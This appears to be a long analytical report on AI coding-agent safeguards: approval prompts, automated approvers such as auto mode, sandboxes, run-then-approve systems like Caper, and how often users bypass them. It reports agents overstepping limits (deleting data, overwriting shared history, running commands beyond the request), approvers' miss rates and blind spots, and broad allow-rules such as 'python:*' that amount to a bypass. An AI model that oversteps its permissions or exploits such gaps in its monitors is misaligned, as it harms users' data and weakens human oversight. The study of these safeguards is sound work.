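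The researchers tested four models on office-style computer tasks and scored them for safety and completion, each from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent uses tools, data or information in ways the rules forbid. The completion score gives partial credit for unfinished work. The table shows how both scores changed when the researchers added the strictest version.

| Model | Safety adherence | Task completion |
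|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.09 | −8.43 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.29 | −1.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | +5.78 | −4.66 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +2.69 | +0.09 |

The trade-off between safety and task completion depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.6-Terra lost about 0.8 points of completion for each point of safety gained, while Qwen3.5-27B lost only about 0.15. The trade-off also depends on the type of work. In simulated household tasks, the strict guardrail lowered task success by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points for three of the models and did not change it for Qwen3.5-27B. The share of tasks that agents finished both successfully and safely rose for Gemini-3.7-Flash and fell for the other three models.

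The researchers give no margins of error for these scores, and one result suggests that differences of a few points may not mean much. GPT-5.6-Terra's completion score on the computer tasks fell by 6.50 points when it could ignore the predictions, more than when it had to obey them, even though it asked for a prediction in only a quarter of the tasks.

The effect on computing is much clearer. With the strict guardrail, the agent used 6.31 times as many tokens per computer task as it did with no guardrail (about 850,000 instead of 135,000), and 3.15 times as many per household task. A model has to reread the situation and the rules for each prediction, and each blocked action leads to a new proposal and another prediction. Davidovich and colleagues cite a 2.8-fold increase in tokens for CaMeL, a system that enforces a fixed security policy. Auto mode should need far fewer tokens, because it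 skips routine actions and usually produces a single token for the rest, but Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure.

More accurate warnings might not reduce the guardrail's effect on task completion. One test replaced Qwen3.5-27B's predictions with the results of actually trying each action in a separate copy of the environment. The completion score was 78.3, compared with 82.4 for ordinary predictions, and the safety score was about the same. Another test reversed the predictions, so that the guardrail blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Completion fell to 13.7, and the safety score rose to 90.1 because an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules.

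### Costs without good measurements

There seem to be no good public figures for how long agents wait for people to answer approval prompts, although vendors could calculate this from their own records. It is also unclear how much concentration a developer loses to each interruption. Leaving either the wait or the lost concentration out of the break-even rule understates the burden of prompts.

It is equally unclear how many hours administrators spend maintaining sandboxes and lists of approved actions, or how much storage and time it takes to keep copies, restore them and redo the work that a rollback discards. The hardest effect to measure is the work people never attempt because a safeguard makes it impractical. Benchmarks can't detect this because they test only tasks that someone has already chosen.

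A vendor could properly measure how much approval prompts reduce an agent's usefulness by giving auto mode to a random half of its customers a month before the rest. It would compare how much of each group's code was still in use several months later and how much time colleagues spent reviewing it. The same design would work for a new sandbox if the vendor also counted the hours spent configuring it.

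| Safeguard | Kind of cost | Measured size | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Waiting and attention | Auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests | Weak: a vendor's figure with no published method |
| Automated approver | False blocks, delay and computing | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked | Fair for false blocks, from Anthropic's own staff; no figures for delay or tokens |
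| Product sandbox | Upkeep and broken tasks | No figure for either; prompts fell by 84% | Weak: a vendor's internal figure for the benefit only |
| Hardened environment | Failed tasks and computing | Success down 7.1 to 18.3 points; cost up 16.0% to 167.3% | Good, but from one benchmark, with agents that didn't know the rules |
| Model provider's refusals | Failed tasks | At most 2.2 points of success per agent | Fair: a by-product of the same experiment |
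| Written rules | Misapplied instructions | Pass rate down 7.7 points, or 1.3 without Codex CLI | Fair: planned in advance, but one run each and one scorer |
| Predictive guardrail | Unfinished work and computing | On computer tasks, completion between 0.09 points higher and 8.43 lower, with 6.31 times the tokens | Good for tokens; fair for completion, with no margins of error |
| Veto on actions that are hard to undo | Unfinished work | Reward down more than 0.2 out of 1 for two stronger models on POLAR's shop tasks | Fair: simulated customers, with gains for some weaker models |
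| Rollback | Storage, recovery time and lost work | No good figure | None |

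## How much harm each safeguard prevents

A safeguard that slows an agent down may still be worth having if it stops enough harmful actions. Researchers usually measure this by planting dangerous actions and counting how many the safeguard misses. In Anthropic's largest test, an automated approver stopped far more of the obviously dangerous commands than people did. Automated approvers do worse when the danger is in a file that the command runs, and they sometimes mistake a vague request for permission. Trying a command in a disposable copy of the project reveals much of the hidden danger, but it doesn't help with effects outside the copy, such as a sent message.

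### Testers who approved dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people judge approval prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

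In Anthropic's counts, only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's approver blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

If these testers had also reviewed everything auto mode allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, so the commands auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

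Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. In the earlier example, an 83-cent prompt guards against a one-in-1,000 chance of harm. At the early refusal rate, that prompt would pay for itself if the possible loss were above about $4,900. After 50 prompts, the loss would have to be above about $16,700.

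Approval fatigue probably explains some of this fall. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the command. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly those who approved everything quickly, the figures exaggerate how much any one person tires. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands near the start.

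Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment, and an approver that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's separate tests suggest that auto mode is much more selective than that, but they used other commands and an earlier version. The testers also had nothing at risk, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete their own work.

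### A study in which people refused more than half

People did much better in a smaller study of everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

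One group approved or refused each action. A second group had an automated reviewer that approved some actions and referred the rest to them. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Safeguard | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Average time spent, including setup |
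|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for differences between the actions, Yan estimated that requiring approval for every action blocked 20.1 percentage points more overreach than standing rules (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Automated review blocked 14.5 points more than standing rules (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the results were similar without them.

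The rules blocked so little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 overreach actions, but they also stopped 11 necessary ones. Private information was the one category where "never" would have blocked only overreach, and participants could not have known that when they set the rule.

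Yan's results are compatible with Anthropic's, even though asking participants to approve every action blocked slightly more overreach than automated review did. Yan's automated reviewer could only refer actions to the participants. It referred all seven overreach actions and three of the 11 necessary ones, and the participants approved 46% of the overreach. If the reviewer had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions. In both studies, the model identified harmful actions better than people did.

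The larger difference between the studies is in how often people refused a bad action, which was about 60% of the time in Yan's study and 14% in Anthropic's. The number of prompts can't account for most of this gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so they had less time to tire, but Anthropic's testers refused only 17% of bad actions even early on.

The task probably matters more. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and most people can tell whether they want a lounge pass. A dangerous shell command is harder to recognize because it can look much like a safe one. Overreach also made up more than a third of the actions in Yan's study, so participants had a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones.

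The studies also defined bad actions differently. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as bad, even a phone call to confirm a flight. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 approved that call. Excluding it raises this group's refusal rate to 68%. Neither study put real money or data at risk, so neither shows how people behave when a mistake would hurt them.

Anthropic sells auto mode and published its experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It hasn't released the planted commands, so nobody else can check how obvious they were. Yan had no institutional or employer funding and registered the main comparisons in advance, but tested far fewer people, on one scripted day that took about 11 minutes.

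Yan's results show no sign that removing eight of 18 prompts improved people's judgment of the others. The group with 10 prompts approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% for the group with 18. The difference may be due to chance, and such a short session can't show what happens over a week.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode's approver normally checks shell commands, web requests, the use of outside tools, changes elsewhere on the computer and work handed to a second agent. Auto mode ignores a user's pre-approval if it is broad enough to let the agent run any code.

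The approver sees what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the approver to make a bad decision. It also removes tool output, so instructions hidden in a web page never reach the approver. Without tool output, though, if the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123", the approver can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. A separate detector scans tool output for hidden instructions and warns the agent about them.

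More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including destroying data, turning off logging, running code from unfamiliar sources and skipping safety checks. The approver also has to decide whether the user authorized the action. Under Anthropic's instructions, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them. After a block, the agent is instructed to find a safer route rather than a way around the block.

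The approver's first stage, the quick yes-or-no check, has instructions to block when in doubt. The slower second stage reconsiders only what the first would block. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreach missed, out of 52 cases | 6.6% | 17% |
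| Invented attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also reverses some correct blocks. If one checked action in 20,000 would do $10,000 of damage, as in the earlier example, using the quick check alone would prevent an average of $1,040 more damage per 20,000 actions and add about 1,620 false blocks. That would be worthwhile if each false block cost less than 64 cents, which is plausible when the agent just tries again. But with the quick check alone, a session would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and users would have to approve commands themselves again.

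### Why it misses real overreach

The 17% figure is the most relevant of these rates because it comes from actions agents tried to take. It is also the least precise, since about nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. If people and the approver tend to overlook the same things, the true rate is higher.

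In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The approver identified this as destructive but treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated the approval of one action as permission for a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

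Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in the experiment with paid testers and 17% of the 52 real cases. The lower rate is not clear evidence of better performance, because the planted commands were obviously dangerous and the real cases often weren't. Anthropic acknowledges that careful reviewers may lose protection by switching to auto mode.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested auto mode by inserting invented attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The approver missed 12% of them. After Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public, it missed 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

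A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks, leaving few for the approver to stop. The approver in OpenAI's Codex reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a drop of about 70%. The comparison between companies may not hold, because Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated its approver.

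### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, because planted attacks don't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary work. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, and they came from accounts that allowed Anthropic to use their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, with a severity of at least 7 out of 10, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Deleting rows from a live database is an example of harm at this level.

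These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they can't show which mode is safer. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 30 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flags 476 of the manual sessions and 1,250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. Longer runs with more commands might well trigger more flags. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how many sessions each mode had and how many the system flagged.

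People also choose their mode. Those who do risky work on live systems may prefer manual approval, as Anthropic recommends, and more serious harm would then occur in their sessions under any safeguard. Others in manual mode have pre-approved so many commands that they rarely see a prompt. The comparison is therefore some evidence about how the two modes perform in practice, but weak evidence about how well a person reviews a command compared with a model.

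### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also prevent harm by stopping when it isn't sure what the user wants. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a folder containing some rubbish and a file called ".env.old", which holds the only copy of a company's production passwords. A cautious agent deletes the rubbish but asks about the other files, which keeps it from deleting the passwords as an overeager agent would.

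Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran four coding products on 500 harmless tasks with traps like this one. They switched off the permission systems to see what each product did by itself. OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. The three more permissive products overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. The table shows the three models that the researchers tested in all four products.

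| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, so the software around a model clearly affects how often it overreaches. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, which suggests that its caution did little to reduce its usefulness. But it had ten minutes per task while the others had five, and the researchers left its unfinished runs out of its overreach rates.

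The fixed rules that scored the runs were somewhat too strict. People who reviewed a sample of 50 runs confirmed overreach in only 19 of the 25 that the rules flagged. They found no overreach that the rules had missed. All six disagreements involved one type of trap.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reversed the ranking. It found overreach in 36.2% of OpenHands runs on average, and in as many as 57.2% with one model. The other three products averaged between 11.2% and 16.1%.

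The new test counted any unrequested addition or deletion of a file as overreach, even one the user would have welcomed. It also included more of the scenarios that each agent had already failed, and added pressure, such as a note that a demonstration was five minutes away. Some of the models had also changed. OpenHands may therefore leave more stray files while being less likely to delete passwords, but the published averages don't separate these two kinds of overreach.

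Together, the two studies give only weak support for asking as a safeguard. The products differ in many ways besides how readily they ask, and neither study turned asking on and off within one product. The runs were also automated, so nobody answered the agent's questions. In real use, a tired person might tell the agent to go ahead.

The first study also tested a much simpler safeguard, stating in the request what the agent may touch. On 76 hand-picked pairs of tasks that differed only in this statement, removing it raised Claude Code's overreach rate from 0.0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the broader set of 500 tasks, where the wording, files and traps also varied, an explicit limit lowered the rate by only about 3 percentage points. A sentence about scope takes almost no effort to write, so even this small reduction may be worthwhile, but the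 user has to foresee what the agent might do.

### Running a command before approving it

People and automated approvers usually judge a command before anyone knows what it will do. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files and rebuild a program, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". The first half of that command runs whatever the project's Makefile lists under "clean". That could delete only the build folder, which is easy to recreate, or it could delete the source code and its entire history. An approver that reads only the command can't tell which it will delete.

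Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no internet access.
2. It runs the command there, records what the command does and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the recording to a short report of changed files, attempted network connections, output and any reading of passwords or keys. The typical report is under one kilobyte, compared with about 62 kilobytes for the full recording.
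4. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In the second project, the report would list the deleted source code, and Caper could restore it before the agent's next step. In one recorded test, the agent ran a command to update a database, and the command also deleted three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. Caper blocked the command, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the update.

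Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. SABER has 682 coding tasks in which carrying out a reasonable-looking request carelessly can leak a password, destroy data or weaken security. YoloFS-Ext, which the researchers built themselves, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a false block. Here are the results for Caper and two of the existing systems:

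| System | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | YoloFS-Ext: completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Auto mode, run with other companies' models | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS, which shows the agent its changes | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

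Caper reduced harmful outcomes on SABER to 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six existing systems. The improvement was larger on YoloFS-Ext, as one would expect, since its tasks hide the danger from text-based approvers. The SABER figures use scoring rules that Wu and colleagues corrected because the original rules counted some harmless actions as harmful. Caper also had the lowest rate under the original rules, at 9.0%.

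The auto mode figures come from tests with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the approver, so they don't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. A fairer comparison kept both models and Claude Code but replaced the built-in approver with Caper. On SABER, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, it was 62.7% with the built-in approver and only 6.9% with Caper.

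The report of observed effects helped mainly by reducing false blocks. Without it, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the command's effects instead, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver blocked just as many safe twins. With the observed effects, it blocked one of the 102 twins (1.0%). Observed results did not improve task completion for the predictive guardrail on office tasks, perhaps because those actions had fewer hidden effects.

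The 1.0% figure probably understates how often Caper gets in the way. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. Every task contained a danger, so many of those blocks must have been correct, but SABER has no safe versions of its tasks that would reveal the incorrect ones. The share of tasks completed safely was 8.8 percentage points lower than with no approval, while the share that the agent declined or paused for the user rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. So on these tasks, Caper prevented harm partly because the agent left work undone. On YoloFS-Ext, Caper more than tripled the share of tasks completed safely, because the agent could often do the job another way after a rollback.

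Caper also makes tasks slower and more expensive. The approver typically took 3.2 seconds per command, and the snapshot and recording added about half a second, or 1.5 seconds if Caper had to restore the snapshot. This adds roughly 40 seconds to a SABER task, which has about ten commands. The computing cost of a task rose from 0.6 to 1.9 cents. A weaker approver saved some of that money, but harm still occurred in a third of the YoloFS-Ext tasks, even with the report.

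How much harm rollback prevents depends on who decides to use it. YoloFS records the changes a command makes and lets the agent undo them. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, three of the 66 where the agent undid changes ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 where it undid nothing. The experiment left out YoloFS's usual step of having a person review changes before they become permanent. A careful reviewer could have caught some of the harmful changes that remained. But on SABER, YoloFS prevented no harm overall, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

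Caper avoids that problem by cutting off internet access, which also limits its uses. It can block a script that tries to send out a password, because the attempt fails and appears in the report. It can't test sending an invoice or changing a customer record on another company's server, because the test would actually send the invoice or change the record. Wu and colleagues suggest redirecting such requests to a stand-in that records them and returns a placeholder reply. The approver could then see the recipient and the amount, but the software would have to send the request again to make the payment, and restoring a snapshot wouldn't reverse it.

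## How many users switch safeguards off, and why

Many users switch these safeguards off. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. About half of the people who used the product from the command line had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It is harder to tell how often this is careless, because the figures don't separate developers working in disposable containers from those working on laptops full of customer records.

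### What the usage figures count

The figures in this table all come from Anthropic, which mostly doesn't state the sample size or the period behind them.

| What Claude Code users did | Share | Share of what | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 93% | Prompts | Published March 2026 |
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% | Prompts | Published August 2026 |
| Approved a plan | 61% | Plans presented for approval | Published August 2026 |
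| Started in bypass mode | 25% | Interactive sessions | Published August 2026 |
| Had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Users | Published August 2026 |
| Had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users | June 2026 |
| Let every action run without approval | About 20% for new users, over 40% after about 750 sessions | Sessions | Published February 2026 |

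Someone who judged every prompt correctly would still approve nearly all of them, because nearly all the actions are harmless. If one in 20,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, that person would approve 99.995%. Anthropic thinks the 97% approval rate suggests that many users click without reading, but the experiment in which paid testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of inattention.

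Anthropic contrasts permission prompts with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. Users may well read plans more closely, but plans also contain more to object to. Someone who objected to 3% of individual decisions would reject 39% of plans with 16 unrelated decisions each.

Users refused 7% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figure and 3% in August. They may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The people who refused most often may also have moved to auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March, and so dropped out of the count.

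The 25% figure counts sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. For example, if 10 of every 100 users start 30 sessions a week each, all in bypass mode, and the other 90 start 10 each and never use it, then 25% of sessions are in bypass mode but only 10% of users use it. The 62% figure counts users, but it includes anyone who has clicked "don't ask again" for one harmless command.

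According to Anthropic, the share of command-line users with an allow-rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. At that pace everyone would have one by the middle of 2027, so the growth has to slow. Because a rule stays in the settings until someone removes it, the share can keep rising even if people write new rules no more often than before.

### Why one rule can amount to a bypass

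When Claude Code asks to run a command in manual mode, the user can approve it once or allow it from then on, according to Anthropic's documentation. The second option needs a rule broad enough to cover similar commands, or the user would keep getting prompts. If a programmer has approved several Python scripts in a row, Claude Code may suggest the rule "python:*", which allows any command that begins with "python".

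Python is a general programming language, so a command that begins with `python` can do almost anything the user's account can do. The agent can write a short program that deletes a folder, uploads a password file or starts another shell command, then run it without asking. Requiring approval for the ordinary delete command doesn't prevent the deletion, because the program doesn't need that command.

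Such a rule is still slightly safer than bypass mode, because other commands still trigger approval prompts. Those prompts might catch an agent that overreaches with an ordinary command. They offer little protection against prompt injection, because an attacker can write hidden instructions telling the agent to use Python.

Auto mode ignores these broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who switches to manual mode to review a high-stakes change, as Anthropic advises, therefore also restores the old "python:*" rule. The agent can then run Python programs that neither a person nor the approver has checked.

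Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command outright and another 43% have rules like "python:*". It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those who have written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who has written a rule has written one that is nearly a bypass. If they are shares of those who have written a rule, about 24% of all active command-line users have written one that is nearly a bypass.

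UpGuard (2026), a security company, also found many broad permission rules in 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public GitHub repositories. Each file lists the permissions for one project.

| Command the agent may run without asking | Files | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| find | 29.0% | Searching for files, and running any other command along the way |
| rm | 22.2% | Deleting files |
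| curl | 21.3% | Downloading from websites, or uploading to them |
| git push | 19.7% | Sending code changes to a shared repository |
| python | 14.5% | Running any Python program |
| node | 14.4% | Running any JavaScript program |
| bash | 2.6% | Running any shell command |

The most common of these rules, which allows "find", looks the least dangerous. A developer who adds it probably wants the agent to look for files, and may not know that the command can also run other programs. Only 1.1% of the files contained any rule forbidding an action.

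These files are not a random sample. Developers normally keep such files out of public repositories, so the ones who didn't may be less experienced or careful than most, or may have been working on hobby projects. The count also leaves Anthropic's figures ambiguous, because a developer with five projects might have a broad rule in only one of them.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit at OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always let Codex start another copy of itself with its checks turned off. OpenAI's employees probably understand the risks of agents better than most people, so ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason for such rules.

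Until April 2026, Codex users had two main choices. In the default mode, the agent worked in a sandbox and had to ask before doing anything outside it. Full Access mode removed both the sandbox and the prompts. Trębacz and colleagues say that users chose Full Access out of frustration with the default mode, but they don't say how many. Neither their figures nor Anthropic's cover Cursor or the coding agents from Google and GitHub, whose users may behave differently.

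### Neglect, or another way of supervising

People give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience with it. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval about 20% of the time, while users with about 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise, because interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to 9%.

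But experienced users could interrupt more and still check less overall. A user who approves each action can also stop one by refusing it. If a turn had five prompts and the user refused 3% of prompts, about 14% of turns would include at least one refusal. Unless Anthropic counts refusals as interruptions, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would not make up for the lost refusals.

The rise may also have more to do with who becomes a heavy user than with how experience changes people. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These people may have wanted the agent to act more independently from the start. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences.

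The survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, conducted in August and September 2026, gives some support to both readings. Most respondents supervise their agents in some way, with 57% saying they watch the output and intervene when needed and 56% saying they inspect the changes to the code. Only 20% keep logs of the agent's actions or audit them. If supervision has changed form, it now seems to cover the code much better than the commands. A command that sends a password to a stranger may leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code could miss it.

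Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one of them without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were more careful about four of the seven types, including destructive commands.

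Respondents who knew about the danger were less careful when approving actions. Of the 147 who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who hadn't. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The association would also fit normalization of deviance, if people hear about accidents elsewhere while their own work goes well. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were less careful than the rest about six of the seven types of action.

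These answers don't show how many approvals were mistakes, since skipping a close review can be sensible for a familiar, harmless action. The survey also didn't ask about allow-rules, so a developer who had pre-approved nearly everything could truthfully say they closely reviewed every request that still appeared.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions and could choose more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Many also said they saved their attention for requests that seemed dangerous, with 76.6% looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they hadn't expected.

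Paying attention only to risky requests roughly follows the break-even rule. It works if people can recognize a risky request at a glance, but the tester experiment suggests they often can't.

### Interruption and deadlines

The most obvious reason users switch off approval prompts is that there are so many of them. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four instructions, so a user who had to approve every action would make around 40 decisions per session. Claude Code's manual mode requires fewer approvals because it lets the agent read files without asking.

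Experts would face more approval prompts than beginners. When Claude rated a user as an expert in the task, each instruction led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. The users best able to judge these prompts may therefore have the strongest reason to stop reading them.

A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts but may still leave too many. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 internal Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, about one in 14, would each have interrupted someone for approval in the default mode, often for something as ordinary as a small script or a request to a website.

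Some companies have seen permission fatigue lead users to bypass the checks. Anthropic says that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because this fatigue was pushing its engineers towards turning the checks off entirely. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a member of Gusto's AI tools team says the fatigue slowed his colleagues down. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer an automated approver as the remedy, so they have a commercial reason to blame the prompts. But the independent interviews support their explanation, and one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reading and approving each request was "exhausting".

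Interruptions may also affect how carefully people check everything else. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half the respondents said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to say this, but the correlation was weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and doesn't show which caused the other.

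Deadlines can make people skip checks they would otherwise do. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that if he had three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything". He would test the result and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when he was in a hurry. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or read only part of it because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information.

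Rarer or clearer prompts would make interruptions less of a problem, but they may do little for someone with three hours left to finish a task. Time pressure weakens any safeguard that depends on a person's attention, including a review at the end. It has less effect on a sandbox set up beforehand, unless the sandbox itself is delaying the work.

### Habit and trust

Some people stop reading the prompts because they all look alike, as one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees did. Unlike the tiredness that builds up during a long session, this won't go away after a night's sleep.

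A habit saved in the settings can also outlast its original reason. UpGuard points out that a broad Python rule stays in the file once it is added. A developer might add the rule to finish a batch of tests, and it would still apply months later when the project held customers' data.

Users who start a session in bypass mode do so before seeing which actions the task will involve, so the choice can't be a reaction to that session's prompts. It may reflect annoyance from earlier sessions, a standing preference, or a sensible decision to skip prompts because the agent is running in a container.

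Trust also makes people less cautious, though they can usually give reasons for their trust. In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% were more likely to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had done well several times. Several good results are decent evidence that an agent can do the job, but not that it avoids rare harmful actions.

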